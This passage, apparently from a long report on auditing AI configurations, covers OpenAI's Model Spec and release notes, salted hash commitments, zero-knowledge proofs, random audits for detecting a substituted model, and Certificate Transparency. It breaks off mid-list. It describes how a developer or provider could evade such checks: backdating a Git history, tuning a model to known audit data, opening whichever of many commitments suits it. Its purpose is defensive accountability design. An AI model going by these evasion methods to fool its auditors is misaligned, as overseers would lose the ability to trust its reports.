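All of this assumes that the text of a prompt is worth verifying. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) object that prompts give only weak guarantees of behaviour. They started from 923 records and analysed what 287 papers claim that system-level instructions can do. Some of the papers report that spelling out values in the prompt reduces unsafe outputs, and that companies can adjust a model this way without retraining it. Others find that some models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions, or follow values from their training more reliably than values a user writes. Neumann and colleagues worry that regulators who rely on prompts will get a "false sense of control".

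*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, cites research in which models fail to follow their prompts consistently, especially over many turns or with complex instructions. Anthropic's prompt offers some support for this, since one of the six reminders is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic would hardly need that reminder if Claude reliably followed its instructions without it. Fable 5.1 did follow its prompt when Willison asked for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, an example from the prompt. It refused to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl in almost the prompt's own words, though a request copied from the prompt is about the easiest test possible.

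I think the objection is right about behaviour and leaves the case for publication mostly intact.

Neumann and colleagues separate two assumptions that governing AI through prompts depends on: that reading the instructions reveals what the developer intends the system to do, and that the system then does it. The evidence against the second assumption is strong, but a changelog depends only on the first. In a later article, they accept that prompt records can show when, why and by whom instructions were changed, and can expose gaps between a company's public commitments and its internal practice.

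Evidence of intent can matter a lot in a dispute. Willison remarks that a system prompt often reads like a list of things the model used to do before someone told it not to. If a developer's prompt gains a rule about sedatives and alcohol on 20 February, that suggests the company knew about the danger by then, whether or not the rule worked. The man's lawyer would find this useful, which gives companies a reason not to publish their prompts.

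### Scoring the release notes

If the sedative rule had been a line in a prompt that Anthropic published this way, the five questions would have roughly the following answers.

- Content: good. The man could read the exact wording, though only in the published version of the core prompt. Classifiers, thresholds and the text of reminders are all missing.
- Date: fair. The date on the entry is Anthropic's own, but an outside copy from before 3 March would show that the text existed by then. The daily archive makes such copies much more likely for recent entries than for those of 2024.
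- Completeness: poor. Anthropic itself states that other versions exist, and outsiders have found tool descriptions and feature blocks that it left out.
- Execution: poor. Extracted prompts and statistical tests can support the claim that the app uses the text, but they can't show which version governed one man's chat on one day.
- Effect: none. He would have to test the model, and his screenshot is already a test that it failed.

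## OpenAI's Model Spec and release notes

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and separate release notes about changes to the models. It doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, and neither document contains the settings themselves. The two documents are a good test of how much a public record can establish when the configuration stays secret.

### What the Model Spec is

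OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a much longer second version on 12 February 2025. The second version is 63 pages long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The Spec covers tone, honesty, dangerous requests, and how a model should handle conflicting instructions.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that the company was placing the second version in the public domain under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter or republish the text without asking. The company also put the source text on GitHub and said it would no longer write a blog post for every update. OpenAI says the GitHub repository archives every version released since February 2025. There is also a changelog, and the October 2026 version has a web page with the date in its address. A reader can therefore quote the Spec as it stood on a given day,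 which isn't possible with ChatGPT's prompt unless someone leaks it.

Every rule in the Spec and every instruction a model receives has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, because no user can override the hard rule against it. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally comply, because the rule against abuse has a low authority level.

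### The versions since February 2025

OpenAI has announced these versions, among others:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Much longer text, public-domain licence |
| 12 September 2025 | New order of authority levels, rules for agents (models that take actions on a user's behalf) |
| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm guidance extended to delusions and mania, new section on users' ties to other people |
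| 18 December 2025 | New section for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises, new section on capabilities and limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Text reorganised around five values, most detailed style guidance removed |

The September 2025 change matters most for secret settings. Until then, OpenAI called the top level Platform and gave it the same authority as System, the level of OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI renamed Platform to Root and moved it above System so that readers could see which rules "cannot be overridden in any conversation". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the Spec can contain root-level instructions. Under the Spec, a secret system prompt therefore can't cancel a public root-level rule. If models always obeyed the Spec, readers would know some of the limits on the prompt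 without seeing it.

The October 2026 version weakened this protection in one area by moving the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from Root down to User. A side effect might be an agent deleting files somebody needed while tidying a folder. An explicit user instruction can now override the rule and, as written, so can a secret system message. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

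Mowshowitz's diff of the old and new texts shows why it helps to have the full text as well as the developer's summary. The changelog line he quotes gives the new level of the side-effects rule but not the old one. OpenAI also wrote that it was retiring style guidance, but its summary did not show that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had lost their own sections. Mowshowitz found this change and objected that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style.

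### The gap between a specification and a configuration

OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". It sets out the behaviour the company wants and omits most details of how the company produces that behaviour. It also covers the model but not the product's other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

Suppose the man with the screenshot had used ChatGPT on 3 March 2026. He could have consulted the latest Model Spec announced by then, the version from 18 December 2025, to find out how OpenAI wanted its models to behave that day. If he had been sixteen, he could have cited the new section for teenagers, in which OpenAI tells the model to refuse to take part in substance misuse. But he would have learned nothing about the filter rule. OpenAI could have replaced every classifier and threshold on 4 March without changing a word of the Spec or making it less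 accurate.

One commitment in the Spec directly concerns the configuration. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish its system prompts. A leaked prompt could reveal a breach, but one that showed no breach would be weak evidence of compliance.

The Spec also runs ahead of the models. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour "0-3 months ahead of the present" and gives four reasons why its models don't yet fully match the text:

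- Training may not have caught up with the latest version.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec.
- Training can't cover every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

OpenAI repeated the warning for the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The first reason complicates disputes about a particular day. OpenAI's release notes don't state which version of the Spec the company used to train each model, so a model that answered in March might not have been trained on a rule published in December.

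In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations, each built around one clause. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. They counted a median grade of 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.3 Instant on 84%. Part of the improvement comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

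Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by importance or by how often such requests come up. The grader was also one of the models under test, although people checked its instructions against answers they had labelled themselves. Even so, GPT-5.3 Instant broke the Spec about one time in six on fairly simple, everyday requests. A rule's presence in the Spec is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it in any one conversation.

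### Three entries in the release notes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a page in the company's help centre, is closer to a changelog for deployed products. Most entries announce or retire a model, but a few concern settings or safety problems.

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced an update to the "personality system prompt" of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The entry includes neither the old prompt nor the new one, so readers have to trust that the summary covers everything that matters, whereas they could compare Anthropic's published prompts to see whether anything else had changed. Personality changes can also matter for safety, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

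The entry for 4 February 2026 is about thinking time, which is how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. It gives this history for GPT-5.2 Thinking:

1. On 10 January OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. The same update unintentionally lowered the Extended setting.
2. On 3 February it lowered Standard again.
3. On 4 February it restored Extended to its earlier level.

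For about 25 days, the Extended thinking setting gave users less thinking than it had before. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting this, though it didn't say how large the reductions were. The notes have no separate entry for 10 January, so users who noticed worse answers that month may have found no explanation there. OpenAI might have posted a notice at the time and later merged it into the February entry, but the page has no revision history to check.

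The mistake also shows that a log written by hand can miss unintended changes. An honest employee updating the log on 10 January would have recorded the lower Standard and Light settings and left out Extended, because nobody meant to change it. An automatic copy of the live settings would have included the lower Extended value.

In a one-sentence entry for 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot (a fixed version of the model) deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses. It did so because automated monitoring tools had "detected an increase in content flags". The entry is some of the best evidence in the notes that a safeguard worked, because it shows that the monitoring was running that week and that staff acted on it.

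OpenAI didn't explain how large the increase was or what kind of content was involved, so it is hard to say what the monitoring had found. The new snapshot may have produced more harmful answers, or the filters may have wrongly flagged answers of a different length. The notes have no entry for the original deployment, so anyone who relied on them learned about the snapshot only when OpenAI withdrew it. If the snapshot had raised no flags, OpenAI might never have mentioned it in the notes.

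Some entries are more precise about who gets which model. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had been routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and that it would now send some of those conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant. It did not disclose exactly what triggered the routing.

OpenAI's update to GPT-5.3 Instant is dated 3 March 2026, and one of its aims was to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The entry doesn't give an hour, so if the man had used ChatGPT's Instant model that day, his answer could have come from the old version or the new one. His lawyer would want to know which, particularly if the answer lacked a warning about alcohol.

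OpenAI also records its changes in several places. On 30 October 2026, it reported in its API changelog that context compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it, would run in the background by default in a test version of its tools for building agents. The *Model Release Notes* entry for that date is about a model for biology research and doesn't mention the new default.

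### Why a public repository doesn't prove a date

The Spec's GitHub repository looks like a stronger record than a help page because it uses Git, the program Willison used for his archive of Anthropic's prompts. Each saved change, called a commit, records the state of the files, the name of whoever made it, a date, and the previous commit's hash. Git then computes a hash of all this. If someone alters an old commit, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all later commits.

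But this only helps people who already have a copy of the history or know one of its hashes. The owner of a repository can rebuild the whole chain with new hashes and upload it in place of the old one. Commit dates are no more reliable, because Git takes them from the committer's computer and accepts any date they supply. Willison, for example, openly gave the older entries in his archive artificial timestamps.

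A dishonest developer could use the same feature to backdate the sedative rule:

1. In June, it goes back to the last commit from January.
2. It adds the rule in a new commit and sets the date to 20 February.
3. It recreates every commit from March to June on top of the new one, with the original dates.
4. It replaces the public history with this version.

A first-time visitor to the repository in July would see an ordinary history in which every hash was correct, but someone who had downloaded it in April would find that the hashes no longer matched from February onwards. That person could show a court the earlier copy as proof of the date. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever rewritten the Spec's history in this way, but the repository alone is not enough to rule it out.

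The Model Spec's CC0 licence lets anybody legally keep and republish a complete copy. An unofficial mirror of the repository from October 2025 has only three commits, so OpenAI seems to draft elsewhere and upload finished versions. This makes copies easy to compare, but the commit history shows little about how the text developed between releases.

News coverage can also confirm a date, though smaller updates probably get less of it. On 29 October 2026, both CNA and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported the new version and its five values, and Infobae also summarised the changelog. These reports establish that OpenAI had published the update by that day, but not its exact wording. Mowshowitz quoted several passages in full on 3 November, so OpenAI could not have quietly altered those passages afterwards. Checking the rest of the text would require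 a full copy from the time or a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service certifies that a file existed by a certain moment.

An entry's date in the release notes can differ from the day it appeared. OpenAI announced the October version of the Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, and the release notes entry about the update has the same date. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an outside copy of the notes that records when it first detected each entry, did not detect that entry until 6 November. It had detected another entry dated 29 October on the day itself and a further new entry on 2 November.

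Releasebot may have missed the entry earlier, but OpenAI more likely added it about a week late and gave it the date of the update. This did no harm, because reporters had already covered the new version. If the entry had been about a secret filter and OpenAI's own date had been the only evidence, outsiders could not have told whether the entry was late. Releasebot's records don't resolve the man's case either, because it first recorded all five of OpenAI's March 2026 entries on 19 March, presumably because it started monitoring the page then.

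OpenAI also edits old entries without marking the change. A copy of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from June 2026 has a stray comma in the o4-mini entry and a grammatical error in an entry about a coding model, and both are gone from the August copy. These corrections are harmless, but a more important edit would also go unmarked. The page displays only a note such as "Updated: 2 days ago", and the entry for the launch of GPT-5 has no date.

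### Scoring the Spec and the notes

| Question | Model Spec | Model Release Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Good for intended behaviour, but no prompts, filters or thresholds | Poor: usually a short description of a change, without the setting itself |
| Date | Good for versions that outsiders copied or quoted at the time | Fair: OpenAI's own dates, with some entries apparently added late |
| Completeness | Fair: OpenAI tries to list all its high-level policies but leaves out some finer internal distinctions | Poor: some changes appear only after a problem, or in a different log |
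| Execution | None | Poor: which models OpenAI offered to which users, but not which one answered a request |
| Effect | Fair: average compliance, measured by OpenAI | Poor: occasional reports of a fault or a rollback |

The Spec is a worse record of configuration than Anthropic's prompt archive, but it has some advantages. It applies to the API as well as to ChatGPT, while Anthropic's archive doesn't cover the API. It also depends less on how a developer produces a behaviour. When a line disappears from a prompt, training may have made it unnecessary. A rule in the Spec should normally stay for as long as OpenAI wants the behaviour, whether it comes from training or a prompt. There are exceptions, such as the August 2026 update, which removed guidance that only older models had needed.

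The main advantage of a specification is that it gives outsiders a standard for judging an answer. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a ...". The man could use a prompt archive to show what the developer had told the model, but he would need a separate argument that the answer was wrong. With a specification, he could put his screenshot next to the version for 3 March and point to the rule that the answer broke, without knowing which filters had run. OpenAI could truthfully reply that the Spec is a target and that its models sometimes miss it, but it would then be conceding that the answer failed the company's own standard.

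## Hash commitments to rules that stay secret

Anthropic's release notes and OpenAI's Model Spec can't cover a rule that the developer wants to hide from attackers. The developer in the sedative case could have published a commitment to its rule in February and released the text only when someone disputed it in June. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares a commitment to a sealed document left with a third party, except that nobody has to guard the commitment.

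### Salts, hiding and binding

A developer can build a commitment from an ordinary hash function:

c = H(salt || text)

The developer publishes c = H(salt || text), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || joins two strings end to end. The salt is random data that the developer generates for this one commitment. To open the commitment, the developer releases the salt and the text. Anyone can then join them, hash the result and compare it with c.

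A commitment should be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the text, and binding, meaning that the developer can't open c to a different text. Hiding depends mostly on the salt, while binding comes from the hash function, since nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

The salt also needs a fixed length. Suppose the developer commits to the line "Do not answer questions about sedative doses" in a format that allows a salt of any length. It could later claim that "Do not" was the end of the salt and that the text began with "answer". The hash would still match, because the salt and text join to form the same string. A published format that reserves exactly the first 256 bits for the salt prevents this.

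### Guessing a secret from its hash

Without a salt, an attacker can often work out the secret by guessing. Suppose the developer publishes the plain hash of a line that reads "threshold = 0.70". If thresholds run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are only 101 candidates. The attacker can hash every candidate line and find the match in well under a second, even if the hash function is secure.

Longer texts are safer only if the attacker doesn't know most of the content. Prompts leak easily, so suppose the attacker has last month's 200-line version. The developer adds a line that reads "Block:" followed by the name of a drug, and publishes the hash of the new version. With a list of 20,000 drug names and 201 places where the line could go, the attacker has about 4 million candidates, which an ordinary laptop can hash in minutes.

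A 256-bit salt stops both attacks because the attacker has to guess the salt and the text together. There are 2^256 possible salts, so a computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than 10^57 years to try them all with one candidate threshold.

This only works if the developer keeps the salt secret until the opening. (Websites also salt stored passwords, but usually keep the salts next to the hashes.) A short salt is not much better than none, since with a four-digit salt the attacker would have about a million combinations of salt and threshold to try.

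The developer also needs a new salt for every commitment. If it reused one, opening a single commitment would reveal the salt and let outsiders test guesses about all the others. Reuse would also show attackers when a setting changed, because an unchanged text would produce the same hash each time. With fresh salts, the developer can publish a commitment every day without revealing whether a threshold has changed.

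Salting a hash prevents outsiders from using it to check a leak. Patsakis and colleagues could not confirm that the leaked prompts they studied were accurate, and a published plain hash of each prompt would have let them check. For a prompt that will probably leak anyway, a developer might reasonably publish a plain hash and salt only the hashes of term lists and thresholds.

### Proving the date

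A commitment, like a release note, needs an outside record of its date. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal.

A timestamping service is more convenient. It receives a hash, adds the time and signs the result. But a customer could bribe the service to sign a false time. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta dealt with this problem in the early 1990s by linking the timestamps together:

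1. A customer sends the service a hash, such as a commitment.
2. The service combines it with the time and with a hash of the previous customer's certificate, then signs the combination as a new certificate.
3. The next customer's certificate includes a hash of this one, and so on.

To backdate the sedative rule, the service would have to insert a certificate into February's part of the chain. That would change every later link, and the new links wouldn't match the certificates that other customers already held. The service can strengthen the chain by printing its latest hash in a newspaper. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began doing this every week in the *New York Times* in the 1990s. Each printed hash depends on everything before it in the chain, so it covers all the customers, and changing it would mean changing the copies in libraries.

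A weekly notice gives only a rough date. If the developer made its commitment on 27 February and the newspaper printed the hash on 5 March, the notice alone wouldn't prove that the rule existed on 3 March. The man would need certificates from other customers in between.

Timestamps also give only a latest possible date, so the text could be much older. To show that a commitment is new, the developer can include a value that nobody could have known in advance, such as a number from NIST's public randomness beacon. The rule itself may still be old, because an old rule can go into a new commitment. Including such a value is still useful for daily commitments, because it stops a developer from preparing a year's worth in January and releasing them on schedule regardless of what its servers are running.

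### Accountable Algorithms

The man can learn what the rule was from an opened and dated commitment, but not whether the decision about his question followed it. Kroll and colleagues wanted a way to check this even while the rule stays secret. One of their examples is a tax authority choosing whom to audit. If it publishes its criteria, tax cheats will adjust their returns to avoid an audit, but if it keeps them secret, a corrupt official could pick a victim and write the criteria to fit.

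Their method has four steps:

1. Before it makes any decisions, the authority publishes a commitment, A, to the source code of its rule.
2. When it decides a case, it publishes a commitment, B, to the inputs (here, the tax return) and another, C, to the outcome.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C.
4. If the taxpayer objects, a court can order the authority to open the commitments, in private if necessary, and check them.

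Because the authority published A in advance, it can't have written the rule after seeing this year's returns. Every taxpayer's proof also refers to the same A, so taxpayers can tell that the authority used one rule for everybody.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. She can always tell because the colours differ. If they were the same, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

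Balan and colleagues list three requirements for such a proof. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. It must be sound, meaning that nobody can convince the verifier of a false one. It must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. In the example, the woman's perfect score shows completeness, the small chance of guessing right every time gives soundness, and the proof is zero-knowledge because the friend never learns which ball is red. For a computer program, the prover typically breaks the program into a long series of simple calculations and proves that they are all consistent with one another.

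In the sedative case, the developer would prove roughly that it knows a rule and a salt that hash to the value it published on 20 February, and that this rule allows the message. The proof doesn't need to hide the message or the answer, because the man already has both.

If the developer can prove this, the man learns that the rule had a gap without seeing the rule itself. If the rule blocks his message, no such proof is possible, and the answer on his screenshot is evidence that the rule didn't run or that something overrode it. But a successful proof wouldn't show that the rule ran, because a server with no filter would also have let the message through. The developer has little reason to volunteer a proof in either case, so a regulator would probably have to require one for every decision.

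The method is harder to apply to a chatbot's answers because models generate text partly at random. Kroll and colleagues propose deriving all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, so that a reviewer can replay the decision exactly. The seed has to come at least partly from outside, or the operator could rerun the program until it got the result it wanted. A filter that only compares a score with a threshold doesn't have this problem.

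The larger obstacle for AI is the amount of computation, because the prover has to do heavy cryptographic work for every small step of the program. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more. It cites zkLLM, which takes around 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. If the sedative rule was a list of blocked terms, a proof about it should take much less computation, because checking a list involves far fewer steps. If the rule was a trained classifier, the amount of computation would depend on the classifier's size.

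### Opening a declaration in stages

In arms control, a state may have to commit to hundreds of secrets at once and reveal them over several years. The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites early in any disarmament deal, but North Korea doesn't want to hand over a list that would help the US choose targets if the talks collapsed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explores early commitments as a way around such reluctance. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme in which North Korea would commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it site by site.

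They lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over the map. North Korea commits separately for each point to either a description of the site there or a statement that there is none. Only 100 to 200 of the points would have sites. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, reduces the commitments to a single value short enough to write on a piece of paper. North Korea can later open any point without revealing anything about the others.

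The empty points are there to catch omissions. If the US suspects activity at a place that North Korea hasn't yet revealed, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must show whether its declaration includes a site there. If it does, the two sides wait for the planned inspection. Otherwise, inspectors visit to check that nothing forbidden is going on. North Korea can't add the site after the challenge, because it has already committed to that point being empty.

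An AI developer could use this idea to address completeness, which the public changelogs handle badly. Instead of a map, it would publish a table with a slot for every combination of layer, product, user group and day. Six layers, four products and five user groups would need 43,800 slots a year, fewer than the North Korean grid has. The developer would commit to something in every slot, even if only to "no rule". The man could then ask the developer to open the slot for the input filter on free accounts on 3 March, and it couldn't claim to have forgotten an exception that staff added on 1 March.

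But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a developer draws up its own list of layers and outsiders can't challenge a layer they have never heard of. With North Korea, everyone agrees on the map, and satellites can spot a site missing from the declaration. If Anthropic had left the hidden restriction on Fable 5 out of both its system card and such a table, every slot in the table could still have been accurate.

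Philippe and colleagues also divide each site's entry into levels. The outer level gives the type of facility, its location and its status, plus a hash of the inner level, which covers the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer level long before the inner one. A developer could do the same with a filter, first revealing that it had a rule about medication doses and releasing the list of drugs only after replacing it. The inner level would need its own salt, because opening the outer level reveals the inner hash, and anyone could then test guesses against it.

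If a secret is kept for decades, the hash function that protects it may be broken in that time. Researchers have already produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A developer that still used SHA-1 might be able to prepare two versions of a rule that match the same commitment. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two hash functions so that the commitment stays binding as long as either one remains secure. This also lets each side choose a function that it trusts.

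Only North Korea has to make commitments in this scheme. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) design a scheme for the United States and Russia, which both have warheads to hide. It combines American and Russian hash functions and chains the commitments for each warhead over its lifetime, so that neither country can alter a warhead's recorded history undetected.

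Both sides have secrets in an AI audit too. The developer hides its model and rules, and the auditor has to hide the test questions, or at least the fact that they are a test.

### Random audits of a committed model

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, rely on the auditor's disguise. They want to catch providers that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, and their system works as follows:

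1. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run.
2. With each answer, it sends the user a commitment to the logits, the scores from which the model chose each token.
3. An auditor sends queries that look like any other customer's and reveals who it is only after the answers arrive.
4. The provider then has to prove how far the logits in its commitment are from the ones that the advertised model would have produced.

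The proof measures a distance rather than requiring an exact match because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different runs. If most of the differences are tiny, they are probably rounding errors. A different model produces many large differences.

Guo and colleagues tried this on four open models. When they substituted a smaller model, the test flagged between 42% and 99% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When they ran the right model at lower numerical precision, a subtler way to save money, it flagged only 1.3% to 10.3%. They estimate that the test would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. They extrapolated this figure because they tested only a few thousand answers and the test flagged none of the honest ones.

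A low detection rate can be enough if the auditor asks often. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the cheating. Each audit then has a one in a thousand chance of success, and the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

A large provider answers far more queries than that in a day. Recording the logits and committing to them slowed the test system by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the answer, but the provider only has to prove the audited queries. The prototype computed the proofs inside a protected area of a processor, without zero-knowledge cryptography, so an auditor would have to trust the chip.

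Random queries work much less well for auditing a safety rule that rarely applies. Suppose a rule affects 0.03% of traffic, like Fable 5's hidden restriction, and the auditor's test catches 1% of affected answers. The auditor would need about a million random queries to have a 95% chance of catching one case. If the test also wrongly flagged one honest answer in 100,000, those queries would produce about ten false alarms and three real detections. An auditor who suspected a particular rule would do better to send questions aimed at it, although the provider might then recognise the audit.

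Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, but a developer that quietly switches off a filter may have different reasons. Their system doesn't cover system prompts or filters, but a developer could in principle commit to its secret prompt along with the model and have the proof cover both.

The man would have received a commitment with his answer on 3 March. It might be useless by June, because the provider can delete the recorded data after a set period if the user hasn't asked for an audit. Storage needs hardly justify a short period, since the data takes up only about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models.

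Anchuri and colleagues reduce the computation needed for proofs by checking only part of the model's calculation. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the values along it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the provider has to reveal some of the model's internal values, so the method isn't zero-knowledge, and its guarantee covers only substitute models that behave very differently from the advertised one. A small change to a safety classifier might well go unnoticed.

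### Valid proofs about the wrong data

A provider can commit to a model, serve exactly that model, give a valid proof about it and still mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to decide claims. The company keeps the model secret but commits to it and proves in zero knowledge that it is accurate on the auditor's test cases. If the company saw those cases before it committed, it could have prepared a model that does well on them but unjustly rejects real customers' claims.

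In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then got less than 30% right on new cases of the same kind. They also reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the papers don't specify when the provider sees the test data, or they suggest using public datasets, which the provider can study in advance. Luck and colleagues say the cryptography in these schemes isn't broken. The proofs are correct, but they cover only the audit data, and an auditor wants to know how the model will treat people who aren't in that data.

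Their solution changes the order so that the provider commits to the model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and the provider proves how the model does on them. With 10,000 cases, a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points over the limit has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing. With 40,000 cases, the same holds for a margin of two points.

This matters for AI safety because one of the five questions is about effect, and the obvious way to test a secret filter's effect is to run it on known jailbreaks. If those jailbreaks are public, the developer can tune the filter to them and learn little about new attacks. An auditor should therefore write the test prompts after the developer has committed to the filter, and shouldn't reuse them once the developer has seen them. This takes a lot of work when the filter changes often, because each retrained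 classifier would need a new commitment and new prompts.

### Multiple commitments and missing openings

The remaining problems arise when a developer uses commitments dishonestly or carelessly. For example, it could commit to all 101 possible thresholds in February, then in June open whichever one suited its defence. Each commitment would be valid and correctly dated. Stock tipsters have used a similar trick, sending different predictions to different people and later reminding those who had received the correct one. If the developer spread its commitments over several newspapers and timestamping services, probably nobody would notice how many there were. The best safeguard is to allow only one commitment per setting per day and require them all to be in a single public log, where outsiders can count them.

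A developer can also refuse to open a commitment, or publish a random number that it could never have opened. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that an observer would then know that something was wrong but not what it was. The text might never have existed, or it might be embarrassing. A court can assume the worst, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. An observer without the backing of a court or regulator would be left with 64 meaningless characters. The developer could show that the commitment isn't a random number by proving in zero knowledge, on the day it publishes the commitment, that it knows a text and a salt that match it, but it could still delete both the next day.

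Honest developers can also lose the salt or the exact text. A company that loses the salt can't recover it by guessing, because it would have to search the same 2^256 possibilities as an attacker. A copy of the text with one stray space won't work either, because it produces a different hash. Outsiders can't distinguish such an accident from the deliberate destruction of evidence.

Escrow protects against the developer later refusing to reveal the text or losing it. The developer deposits the text and salt with a third party, which immediately checks that they match the published commitment and promises to open it on a schedule fixed in advance. One suggestion for whole AI models is to tie the release to a condition, such as openly available models having overtaken the deposited one on every tracked risk. By then, releasing it should give attackers little they don't already have.

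For a filter rule, a date, such as 90 days after the developer replaces the rule, would probably work better than a condition, because somebody has to judge whether a condition is met and the developer has an interest in that decision. The third party would also become an attractive target, because it would hold the secret rules of every developer that used it. Splitting each deposit among five trustees, so that any three can open it together, would reduce that risk.

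None of this proves that the rule was ever in use, because a running system can differ from the approved text. In many parts of the United States, voting software must be certified before an election, but according to *Accountable Algorithms*, some jurisdictions have used newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs. An AI company that discovers a fault in a filter is under similar pressure. Its staff may fix the live system at once and update the file behind the daily commitment a few days later. Without evidence from the servers, such as remote attestation, the developer could correctly open its February commitment in June, and the man still wouldn't know whether anyone had installed the rule.

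## Certificate Transparency

Daily commitments are only useful if outsiders can find and count them all. The largest working system for keeping a public record that outsiders can check in this way is Certificate Transparency (CT), a set of logs that list website certificates. During about a decade of wide use, CT has exposed a large company's mistakes and had failures of its own, and people have argued at length about whether log entries could be partly secret.

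### The problem with certificate authorities

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a domain such as google.com. CAs are organisations whose signatures browsers accept. When someone opens a site over HTTPS, the browser uses the certificate to check that it has connected to the real site. In general, any CA can issue a certificate for any domain, so a bank that chooses its own CA carefully still depends on all the others.

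In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and told nobody outside the company. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user got a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs Google used for its own domains. DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

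Google could detect certificates wrongly issued in its name because it owned a browser, but most companies had no way to find out when a CA they had never dealt with did this to them. DigiNotar couldn't produce a complete list of the certificates it had issued because the intruder had tampered with its records.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed public logs in which domain owners could look for such certificates. Their specification is also known as RFC 6962. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), revised it in 2021, although browsers have kept to the first version. The usual process is:

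1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a log a precertificate, which is a signed preview of the certificate.
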